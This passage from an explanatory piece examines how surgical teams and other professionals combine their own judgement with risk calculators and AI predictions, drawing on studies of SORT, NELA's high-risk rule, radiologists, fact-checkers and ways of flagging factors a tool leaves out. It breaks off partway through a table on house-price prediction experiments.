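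Compared with judgement alone, most of the combined model's improvement came from correctly lowering patients' estimated risks. The College's button and the audit's rule cannot lower an estimate. An accurate lower estimate is useful because, as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals sometimes cancel operations at the last minute when the patient needs a critical care bed and none is free.

The researchers think teams probably noticed unmeasured factors such as frailty, the severity of existing illnesses, the patient's motivation and the technical difficulty of the operation. But the study did not measure how much each factor contributed to the improvement, and teams formally assessed frailty in only 48 patients, or 0.2%.

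The weights also assume that the team makes its estimate independently. If a team sees SORT's 4% first and then chooses a band close to it, the same information enters the equation twice. The team should choose its band before anyone runs SORT. The weights may also need updating. Bedford and colleagues report that SORT has drifted towards overestimating risk over the years, and teams' habits could also change, particularly once they know their estimates will be adjusted down.

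### A rule that only raises the risk

The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit treats every patient as high-risk unless there is evidence otherwise. A patient stays in that category if the score is at least 5% or incomplete, the CFS is at least 5, or a clinician judges the patient to be high-risk. This definition comes from the glossary to the audit's tenth report, published in October 2025. The audit published its eleventh report on 8 October 2026, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Emergency laparotomy* (2026), so hospitals should check that the definition still applies.

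An earlier version of the rule also produced a percentage. For operations between December 2018 and November 2019, the audit used the higher of the score's prediction and the clinical judgement, according to the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit's *NELA Year 6 Hospital Level Data Spreadsheet-2020* (2020). Taking the higher of two estimates exaggerates risk, even when neither estimate is biased. Suppose a patient's risk is really 4%, and the score's and the surgeon's estimates are each equally likely to be 2% or 6%, independently. The higher estimate will be 6% three times out of four, so it averages 5%. The current rule avoids giving the patient an inflated percentage, but it still puts more people in the high-risk category.

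The rule protects patients from a falsely reassuring score. The 78-year-old counts as high-risk because of frailty, despite a score of 4%, and a patient who scores 12% counts as high-risk even if an inexperienced doctor fails to see the danger. The rule misses a high-risk patient only if the score, the frailty rating and the clinician's judgement all underestimate the risk. Treating an incomplete score as high-risk also means that a hospital cannot make a patient look safe by leaving a field blank.

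The drawback is a large number of false alarms. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 patients will die. Each of three independent warning signs is present in 70% of those who will die and 20% of those who will survive.

| Rule | Deaths caught (of 80) | Survivors classed as high-risk (of 920) | Total high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign only | 56 | 184 | 240 |
| Any of three signs | 78 | 449 | 527 |

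The wider rule identifies 22 more of the patients who will die, but it also classes 265 more survivors as high-risk, about 12 for each extra death identified. A hospital with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 false alarms for each true one, so the wider rule is worthwhile. At a 10% threshold the limit is nine, so the hospital would do better with a single sign. Real warning signs overlap, so adding two more would identify fewer extra deaths and raise fewer extra false alarms than in this example.

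The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit classed 52.9% of 23,560 patients as high-risk between April 2023 and April 2024. Of the high-risk patients, 77.6% went straight to critical care after surgery. Another 16.5% went to an ordinary ward, and 4.3% of that group died in hospital. The audit notes that the United Kingdom has fewer critical care beds than comparable countries, and that emergency surgical patients compete for them with patients having planned operations and critically ill patients from other specialties. It has asked for research on where to care for patients near the boundary between risk categories.

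When there are too few beds, staff have to choose among high-risk patients, and the "high-risk" label cannot help them. *Beyond high-risk* (2023) points out that the category combines patients with predicted risks from 5% to 50%. The category also includes a mildly frail patient with a score of 1%. Staff therefore need to see the percentage and the reason for the label as well as the label itself.

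The rule classifies patients with an incomplete score as high-risk, but makes no similar provision for a missing CFS frailty rating. More than a quarter of patients aged 65 or over had no recorded frailty assessment, and 11.2% of those unassessed patients died, about twice the rate among patients rated as not frail. If the surgeon never rates the 78-year-old's frailty, a score of 4% could leave the patient in the low-risk category.

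Raising the risk is cautious when the decision is where to send someone after surgery, because the likely mistake is an unnecessary night in critical care. It is much less clearly cautious when the decision is whether to operate, because an exaggerated risk could lead a surgeon to withhold, or a patient to refuse, an operation that would have helped. Many patients face this choice. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026) describes an audit of 943 patients at 91 hospitals who met the criteria for emergency bowel surgery but did not have it. The College's button is more worrying here than the audit's rule, because surgeons use its percentages when discussing with patients whether to have surgery.

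### Why judgement improved one tool and not another

The SORT study suggests that a tool should include the team's estimate, but a later study of the American College of Surgeons' calculator found no benefit from doing so. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes the later study, which Jayson Marwaha led at a hospital in Boston. Just before an operation, surgeons received a text message asking whether the patient's risk of complications or death was below average, average or above average. The researchers analysed answers about 216 patients. They also built a model from the calculator's inputs, using data on 9,182 patients at the hospital.

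| | SORT study | Marwaha's study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clinical estimate | 17,845 | 216 |
| Outcome | Death | Any complication |
| Answers available | Six bands of risk | Three levels |
| AUROC of judgement alone | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the tool alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of both combined | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The number of inputs is one possible explanation. SORT uses six facts and the College's calculator uses about twenty, which leaves a surgeon less to add. Dyspnoea and heart failure, for example, are already inputs to the College's calculator, so a surgeon's worry about a breathless patient may add no new information. If this explanation is right, clinical judgement should help short scores most, but these two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

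The Boston study's small size alone could explain its result. If 40 of the 216 patients had complications, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.83 would run from about 0.75 to 0.91. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a gain of 0.02, as in the SORT study, would still be easy to miss. The SORT comparison, by contrast, included almost as many patients as all the earlier research combined. Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes*, found 27 studies of surgeons' predictions, with 20,898 patients in total.

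The surgeons in Boston also had less opportunity to show what they knew. For 40.3% of patients they answered "higher than average", which could describe a patient with slightly raised risk or one close to death. The outcome was also harder to predict. Complications include minor infections that may have little to do with how frail a patient looks, and even the College's calculator ranked patients less well for complications (AUROC 0.816) than for death (0.944) in 2013. Some answers came from trainees, who predicted less accurately than senior surgeons. Most of the surgeons worked in trauma and emergency surgery, so the result may not apply to planned operations.

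Gabriel Brat, the study's senior author, suggests that surgeons take in a lot of information that the calculator lacks but have no explicit system for weighting it. This could explain why intuition did worse than the calculator. It doesn't explain as well why combining the two brought no gain, because the combined model could weight the surgeons' answers however the data supported. Either the answers contained little new information, or the study was too small and its question too coarse to detect it.

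A direct test would ask the same teams for percentage estimates and run both tools on the same patients. Until someone does this, the SORT study is good evidence for combining a short score with the team's estimate, but there is no good evidence that a surgeon's overall impression adds anything to a calculator with twenty inputs. A surgeon using the College's calculator has a better case for changing the estimate when they can name a missing factor and say roughly how much it matters.

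### When to measure the factor and add it to the model

Developers should usually add a factor to the model if it is common, measurable and known before the decision. For example, a team's estimate mixes frailty with everything else the team has noticed, so nobody can check whether the team noticed frailty or how much weight it received. Recording a Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS) score and adding it to the model makes it possible to check both.

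Frailty meets these conditions in emergency bowel surgery. In one year, the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit recorded frailty assessments for 9,451 patients aged 65 or over, of whom 3,393 had a CFS of at least 5. That is many times the number in the studies the surgeon had to use to estimate frailty's effect. With a few years of such data, the audit could give each CFS score its own weight and refit the weights for age and ASA class at the same time, so that they no longer account for frailty indirectly.

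The developers would have to decide what to do about patients with no rating. Treating a blank as "not frail" would underestimate their risk, given that 11.2% of unassessed older patients died. The developers could instead give "not assessed" its own weight. Another approach is to show the uncertainty about missing values. Bedford and colleagues describe a model called RUNE, based on the audit's data, which does this by giving each patient a range of possible risks.

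The American College of Surgeons leaves out some variables because they would not significantly improve predictions. Developers who apply this test should also compare predicted and actual deaths among frail patients, because AUROC can hide errors in that group.

The team's estimate is still useful after a factor is added, but its weight should change. If developers added the CFS to the SORT equation and kept the old weight for judgement, they would count frailty twice, once through the CFS rating and again through the team's band. They would need to fit the weights for both together. The weight on judgement would probably fall, and what remained would reflect facts too rare or awkward to record. For example, a surgeon who expects dense scar tissue from earlier operations can take it into account when choosing a band, even though it would be hard to capture in a field on a form.

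## How people misjudge the weight of what they know

Most tools have no input for a clinician's judgement, so clinicians have to combine it with the tool's estimate in their heads. The frailty calculation is an example of how to do this well. It starts from the tool's 4% and moves it as far as the missing fact warrants. Experiments show that people make several errors, some of which lead them to follow a tool too little and others too much, so general advice to trust tools more, or less, can't correct them all.

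### One weight for every case

People often average their own estimate with the tool's. A surgeon who would have guessed 8% sees the calculator's 4% and settles on 6%. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call it naïve advice-weighting when people give the tool the same weight in every case, whether or not they know something it lacks.

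Suppose the calculator gives two patients a 4% risk of death. The surgeon knows nothing about the first patient that the calculator lacks, but would have guessed 8% because surgeons weigh age and sepsis less accurately than the calculator does. The best estimate for this patient is 4%. The second patient's scan shows that almost all of the bowel has died, and the surgeon correctly puts the risk at 90%. The table shows the result of averaging the surgeon's and the calculator's estimates for each patient.

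| Weight on the calculator | First patient (best estimate 4%) | Second patient (best estimate 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 81% |
| 50% | 6% | 47% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 13% |

With equal weights, the first patient's estimate crosses a 5% threshold and the patient takes up a critical care bed unnecessarily, while the second patient's estimate is barely half what it should be. Persuading the surgeon to trust the calculator more would help with the first patient but do harm with the second. Few surgeons would underweight a finding as stark as dead bowel. They are more likely to underweight frailty, because an estimate that falls from 8% back to 6% still looks sensible.

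In the first of three online experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to give its predictions a constant weight, which increased their error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers showed participants the algorithm's inputs. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. This is encouraging for a surgeon who can find out which inputs a calculator uses but not how it weights them.

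The third experiment steered people away from averaging altogether by asking them to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. Forecasting sales is very different from emergency surgery, so the percentages may not carry over, but a surgeon could follow the same instruction.

A hospital may also get more accurate predictions by asking people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves this advantage in simplified models where people's judgements contain random error.

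Suppose a surgeon typically misjudges the risk from the recorded facts by 3 percentage points in either direction, and the extra risk from frailty by 1 point. If the two errors are independent, a full estimate is typically off by √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points, while an adjustment for frailty alone is typically off by 1 point. Teams using SORT give a full estimate. Surgeons using the American College of Surgeons' button make an adjustment, but its size is fixed. Neither tool collects the surgeon's estimate of how much frailty should add to the risk.

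### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a surgeon who adjusts only for private information has to know which information is private. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

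The AI used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so. Only the radiologists had the patient's history, which can matter a good deal. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while having no cough makes cancer more likely.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Participants came closer to this standard when they saw the patient's history. On average, they came no closer when they saw the AI's predictions, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

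The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, people who made only the first error would still do better with the AI than without it, but the second error can make them do worse.

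*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the second error can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%.

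If both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second may add nothing, leaving the chance at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83%. One who also gives the AI's flag only a quarter of its proper weight will arrive at about 17%, which is too high if the evidence is the same and far too low if it is separate. Telling this doctor to take the AI more seriously would correct the underweighting but worsen the error of counting the same evidence twice.

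Amin and colleagues measure the problem with an overlap coefficient, λ, which is the share of the tool's evidence that the person already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, meaning 1 divided by its variance. With τ₀ for what everyone knows before looking at the case, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the tool's, the expected squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is:

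error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would have if the two sets of evidence really were separate. The second is the extra error caused by overlap.

Suppose the person has 100 equally useful pieces of evidence, plus background knowledge worth another 100. The person already has two-thirds of the tool's evidence. The table gives the expected error, scaled so that someone with only the background knowledge would have an error of 1.

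| Tool's pieces of evidence (shared with the person) | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool, ignoring overlap | Person with tool, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (20) | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 90 (60) | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 135 (90) | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.421 |

If the person ignores the overlap, they do slightly worse with the weakest tool than alone, and better with the middle one than either would alone. The strongest tool does better without them. A person who allows for the overlap does best with the tool in every row. In this model, a tool always helps the person if less than half of its evidence is shared. With the figures used here, once more than three-quarters is shared, the person should always leave the decision to whichever of them is stronger, rather than combine their own judgement with the tool's.

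The model is purely theoretical, and nobody can count a surgeon's pieces of evidence. It also assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the tool are. But it suggests that trouble can arise where the surgeon's evidence overlaps with the calculator's inputs. A surgeon's general feeling that a patient is "very ill" probably overlaps heavily with those inputs, because both come from the same notes.

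### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

People may also misjudge how good their evidence is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and paid them more for accurate answers. For each of 30 statements, participants saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Participants could search the web but GPT-4o could not, so they could find information it lacked.

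Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own evidence was useful. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

People may follow good advice too little because they underrate the adviser or because they overrate themselves. These participants mostly overrated themselves. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. The researchers estimated that accuracy would rise by 2.2 percentage points if participants combined the evidence perfectly, by 1.7 if only their overconfidence were corrected, and by just 0.1 if only their underuse of the AI were corrected.

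The radiologists had the opposite problem. A simple model makes the comparison possible:

log-odds of final answer = b × log-odds from the tool + c × log-odds from own evidence

If the two sources are independent and the starting odds are even, both weights should be 1. The next table applies the estimated weights to a case in which the tool gives 90% and the person's own evidence points to 30%. The radiologists' weights come from a 2023 version of their study.

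| | Weight on the tool (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 46% |

The fact-checkers and the radiologists both stick too closely to their own view, the fact-checkers because they are overconfident and the radiologists because they give outside advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If that is right, surgeons probably resemble the radiologists, but two studies of such different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule about experts.

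Asking the radiologists whether they trusted the AI would not have revealed their error, because only 16% of them said in a closing survey that it was inaccurate. They had also studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, so a short introduction is evidently not enough to teach people how much weight to give a tool.

People undervalue other people's evidence too. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched, so distrust of the partner's report cannot explain the difference. A surgeon might likewise give too little weight to frailty that a ward nurse noticed. Recording the frailty as a Clinical Frailty Scale score and applying the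 same ratio whoever made the rating would guard against that.

### The cost of departing from a recommendation

A surgeon can estimate the risk correctly and still make the wrong decision, because overruling a tool may have personal consequences. A surgeon who overrules it has to explain why, whereas one who follows it takes only part of the blame if the patient does badly.

Suppose a hospital's threshold for critical care is a 5% risk of death, so that one missed death counts as much as 19 unnecessary nights there. The calculator classes the 78-year-old as low-risk, but the surgeon correctly puts the risk at 8%. The surgeon also expects a complaint if the patient turns out not to need the bed, and minds the complaint as much as the wasted night. For the surgeon, a false alarm now counts as 2 instead of 1, while a missed death still counts as 19. The surgeon's personal threshold rises to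 2/(2 + 19), or 9.5%, so the patient goes to an ordinary ward.

The same fear can also push the decision the other way. Suppose the tool recommends critical care for another patient, but the surgeon knows something reassuring and puts the risk at 3%. If a death after overruling the tool would feel twice as bad as any other death, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 38), or 2.6%. The 3% risk is above that threshold, so the patient gets a critical care bed that the surgeon thinks is unnecessary. Better training in probability would not help in either case, because the surgeon's probabilities are already right.

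In real decisions, the pressure to follow a tool is hard to separate from belief in it. When hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated families that the tool had marked by mistake, some may have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor to approve closing the case, and others may have believed the score. The radiologists and fact-checkers who took part in experiments had much less to fear, since no patient's care depended on their answers, so those experiments probably understate the pressure to follow a tool at work.

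One remedy is for the tool to make fewer recommendations. Stanford's business school describes a simulated hiring experiment by Jann Spiess and his collaborators in which people made 25 decisions. One version of the algorithm gave recommendations only where a person was likely to be uncertain or wrong. People who used it decided more accurately than those who used a conventional predictive algorithm or none. Participants in a simulation risk little blame, so the improvement may have come mainly from giving advice where it was needed. But withholding a recommendation would also help a person who fears blame, because they would have no recommendation to go against.

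A written rule is a more direct way for a hospital to make the surgeon's decision easier to defend. Under the national audit's rule for frail patients, the surgeon must send the 78-year-old to critical care and would have to justify doing anything else.

### Looking less carefully

Private information is useful only if someone collects it, and a tool's confident estimate can discourage people from doing so. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. People who saw an AI estimate were also less likely to consult outside sources than people who saw none.

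The loss of accuracy was small and occurred mostly on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false. For these, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that participants' own evidence alone would have given the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. These participants lacked information that should have stopped them from following a wrong estimate, but they could have found it with a web search.

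The radiologists had the X-ray in every case and the history in many, yet those who were confident in their own reading did worse, on average, when they also saw the AI's predictions. A tool can therefore mislead people even when they have relevant evidence. However, the study measured average accuracy across many predictions and did not test how many doctors would follow deliberately wrong advice.

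People can thus follow a tool too little and rely on it too much in the same case. A fact-checker who sees a confident estimate may skip the search and then trust a vague memory over the estimate. Similarly, a surgeon who sees a low score might skip the frailty assessment and then adjust the score on a hunch. Assessing frailty before opening the calculator would prevent the first mistake and make the second less likely.

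### Choosing who decides

If people combine evidence badly, a hospital or company may do better to assign each case to either a person or a tool, not both. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for their X-rays, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. That policy assigned most cases to either a radiologist without the AI or the AI alone. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have assigned far more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The AI dated from 2019, so the exact split is a poor guide to current systems.

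The fact-checking researchers tested their policies on new participants, each of whom judged 40 statements under five arrangements. In two of the arrangements, the AI decided the statements it was confident about.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% |
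| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the high-confidence cases improved accuracy and more than halved the time people spent. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases added almost nothing, since an estimate near 50% contains little information. But when a person had to make every decision, as is usual in surgery, seeing the estimate clearly helped. For a yes-or-no answer, showing the estimate as one of three broad levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage, though a surgeon who wants to adjust for frailty still needs the percentage.

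People have less to add when the tool is better. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. They assumed that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, and predicted that people who saw the estimates and made every decision themselves would get only 83.0% right. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy over Sol alone by less than half a percentage point.

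Copying this arrangement in surgery would be risky, because a tool's confidence reflects only its own inputs. A 4% risk of death is a fairly confident prediction of survival. In the worked example, a hospital that let the calculator decide whenever it was confident would use it for all 2,500 patients, including the 626 frail ones whose real risk is 8%. The fact-checkers lost little from a similar policy because they seldom knew enough to correct a confident estimate. Even a statistical rule that combined their answers with GPT-4o's estimates reached only 75.3%.

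Surgeons should therefore rely on a low score alone only after someone has checked for common missing factors and found none. Averaging the score with a personal guess would then probably make it less accurate. If the patient is frail, a fixed ratio or a standing rule means the surgeon doesn't have to weigh the estimate against the frailty rating unaided. The surgeon needs to decide without the calculator only when a fact is as decisive as dead bowel.

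## Telling the decision-maker what was left out

The person who runs a tool is often not the person who acts on its output. Suppose a trainee enters the 78-year-old's details into the calculator and writes "predicted mortality 4%" in the notes. The trainee knows that the patient is frail and that the calculator has no field for frailty. A critical care consultant with one free bed reads the notes that night and has only the number.

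A flag is an explicit statement to the decision-maker that the output does not reflect a named factor. The argument for adding one runs as follows:

- An output reflects only what someone has put into numbers.
- Readers tend to assume that a factor nobody mentions makes no difference.
- The person who built or ran the tool often knows about the gap, and the person deciding may not.
- Whoever knows about the gap should therefore state it next to the output.

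### What a percentage covers

*Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) divides the uncertainty in a risk estimate into five levels, three inside the model and two outside it. The table applies them to the calculator's 4% estimate.

| Level | Example for the 78-year-old |
|---|---|
| Future events | Even if exactly 4% of similar patients die, nobody knows which ones |
| Model parameters | The developers estimated the weights from a limited number of patients |
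| Model structure | Another type of formula might fit the same data and give a different risk |
| Acknowledged inadequacies | The calculator has no field for frailty, and its developers know this |
| Unknown inadequacies | Something that nobody has thought of affects the risk |

In an earlier presentation, Spiegelhalter (2010) attributed the three levels inside the model to unavoidable unpredictability, limited information and limited knowledge. Statisticians can often quantify these. A confidence interval, for example, usually covers the uncertainty in the parameters. If the 4% came from 100 deaths among 2,500 patients, the 95% interval would run from 3.2% to 4.8%. In the worked example, the risk was 8% for frail patients and 2.7% for the others, so the interval contains neither. Seeing the interval might make a consultant more confident in a figure that is wrong for this patient.

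*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) illustrates the same problem with a coin. Someone who has flipped a coin and covered it will normally give heads a probability of one half. But if a trickster supplied the coin, it might have two heads. A listener who hears only "one half" can't tell whether anybody has checked the coin.

### What readers make of silence

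There is less evidence that readers overlook missing factors. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes a "naive" decision-maker who takes the displayed facts at face value and ignores why an algorithm chose them. A naive hiring manager who reads a summary of an application, for example, makes a best guess at the missing details without asking why the summary omits them. This naive reader is an assumption in a mathematical model, and Guo and Spiess expect real people to be only partly naive. But many users of real tools, like the call screeners in Allegheny County, do not know what the inputs are, so they are unlikely to notice when one is missing.

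Experts who write risk assessments can make a similar mistake. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, point out that assessors who make no explicit assumption about an uncertainty they have not quantified still make an implicit one, often that it has no effect.

The calculator's 4%, by contrast, is already an average over frail and fit patients. A consultant who never thinks about frailty will leave a frail patient's estimate at 4%, while one who learns that frailty is missing may take 4% as the risk for a fit patient and raise it too far. A flag can prevent both mistakes if it includes the fact that frailty was left out and that 4% is an average.

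### How warnings get lost

Spiegelhalter and Riesch argue that uncertainty always has an "owner". The missing frailty field is an acknowledged inadequacy for the trainee but an unknown one for a consultant who has never seen the calculator's input form. A short conversation would be enough to make the consultant aware of it.

Van der Bles and colleagues describe a case in which experts' warnings did not fully reach the public. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons as part of its case for war. The intelligence assessments behind it included warnings about the limits of the evidence. An official review in 2004 found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the dossier had left out some of these warnings and had not made others clear enough. A US Senate committee similarly found that intelligence agencies had failed to explain the uncertainties to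 policymakers.

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, part of the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit for British government analysts, warns that a report may keep its central numbers but lose important caveats as it moves up the hierarchy. A warning can disappear from a hospital note just as easily when someone copies a percentage from a screen. The trainee should therefore put the flag in the same sentence as the 4%, because a separate paragraph is easier to leave out.

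### Rules for reporting what has no number

Experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, must look for gaps systematically. One question on the checklist in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* is whether the assessment has excluded any potentially relevant factors. Under the rules Benford and colleagues set out, the experts must quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can, then describe the rest alongside the result.

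For each unquantified uncertainty, they have to cover several points. Suppose the trainee followed these rules for the 78-year-old's lack of help at home:

- Part of the assessment affected: mainly recovery after leaving hospital, and possibly the risk of death within 30 days.
- Cause: the calculator has no field for help at home.
- Direction: having nobody to notice a complication probably raises the risk.
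- Why it is hard to quantify: "lives alone" covers both people with a helpful neighbour and people with no one.
- Assumption behind the 4%: the patient has about as much help as others with the same inputs.
- What would reduce the uncertainty: a call to the family.

Under EFSA's rules, the experts must not describe an unquantified uncertainty as "minor", "large" or "unlikely". Benford and colleagues argue that anyone who can honestly call it minor knows something about its size and should include it in the probability, at least approximately. This rule is useful for the trainee, who might otherwise write that frailty makes the risk "slightly higher". To follow it, the trainee would have to give a range or admit to having no idea.

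All six points would be too much for a consultant to take in at two in the morning. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining what they mean for the decision, because a long list is unhelpful. Designers can follow both sets of rules by putting the full description in the tool's documentation and the most important caveats beside the number.

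The most important caveats differ between patients. A warning about frailty belongs next to the 78-year-old's estimate but would be wasted on most 25-year-olds. A simulation by Guo and Spiess, based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, gives some support for choosing facts case by case. An algorithm chose up to ten facts about each home to show a simulated naive reader. This cut the reader's losses from error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because extra facts sometimes misled the reader more than they helped. Real consultants may behave differently from simulated readers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer list of caveats is always safer.

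According to the toolkit, it may be better to give no number at all when analysts have been able to quantify very little. Analysts should also not present a range as their final result if they know it leaves out substantial uncertainties. The trainee would break this rule by giving the consultant the 95% interval from 3.2% to 4.8% without mentioning frailty.

### Whether to use words or a rough number

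A critic might reply that busy people skip warnings, so the trainee should replace the 4% with a rough figure that allows for frailty. The toolkit partly supports this objection, citing emerging research suggesting that people find worded statements of uncertainty hard to interpret and may entirely ignore what they imply about a number.

People who do read the words may interpret them differently. "The risk may be higher because of frailty" could suggest 5% to one consultant and 20% to another. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) therefore tell EFSA's experts to give a numerical probability before any verbal label, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". If they cannot give a number, they should state explicitly that they cannot assess the probability.

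The critic is right about frailty, because studies give some idea of its effect. For a mildly frail patient whose risk the calculator puts at 4%, they support an estimate of roughly 7% to 10%. That range is imprecise, but it is far more useful to the consultant than a warning that the risk may be higher.

A rough number is possible even with weaker evidence. Benford and colleagues describe a method that needs only limits on probabilities. In their example, the chance that a food contains more than 10 mg/kg of a substance is below 10%, and the chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kg of the food a day is below 5%. The person can take in more than 2 mg a day only if at least one of those amounts is exceeded, so the chance of this is below 15%, whether or not the two uncertainties are related.

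The surgical team can use the same method. Suppose they think there is less than a 5% chance that the average risk for patients with these inputs is above 5%, and less than a 10% chance that the likelihood ratio for frailty is above 3. If both limits hold, the patient's risk is at most 13.6%. The team can therefore be at least 85% certain of that upper limit without estimating either quantity precisely.

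Sometimes, though, a rough number would be a pure guess, because the team may have no idea how much a lack of help at home affects survival over 30 days. If the trainee raised the estimate from 4% to 6% to allow for it, the consultant could not distinguish this 6% from one based on thousands of patients. It is better to leave the estimate at 4% and say that it doesn't account for the lack of help at home. The trainee can add that a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 would raise the risk to the 5% threshold. A consultant who finds that plausible has a reason to call the family.

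Words are also better for the patient's wishes, such as a fear of nursing homes, because these affect the decision but not the risk.

A doctor may reasonably leave out the percentage when the calculation barely applies to the patient. For example, some patients' blood results would have excluded them from the trial behind the HeartMate 3 survival score. The doctor should mention that exclusion first, because it matters more than the percentage.

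Even a good rough estimate should come with a short note of what it includes. If a trainee has already raised the estimate to account for frailty but writes only "8%", a consultant who notices that the patient is frail may raise it again. Writing "8%, including frailty" prevents this double counting.

### What happened when researchers named the missing facts

The case for flags holds only if people who learn about a gap use that information well. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023). They asked 664 US adults to predict house prices with help from a model.

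Participants saw eight facts about each house and the model's prediction of its sale price. The researchers had withheld three of those facts from the model, namely the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. This lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. The researchers chose the houses so that including the missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

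Each person practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group received no prompt about the missing facts. Another received a prompt before practice that named the three facts. The last group received the same prompt and an on-screen reminder highlighting them with every house.

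The reminders changed how people combined the information. The researchers measured how well the model's prediction and the three missing facts could explain each person's answers. With reminders, the unexplained part fell by almost half. This drop came entirely from people with more experience of browsing homes for sale, who relied more on their own reading of all the facts when they had no reminders. The reminders also led less experienced people to give more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

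However, accuracy did not clearly improve. The next table gives the error figures in standardised units, and a negative figure means smaller errors than in the group without prompts.

| Group | How much closer to the true price than the model, on average | Change in error, less experienced | Change in error, more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 | – | – |
| One prompt before practice | $15,560 | +0.035 | −0.028 |
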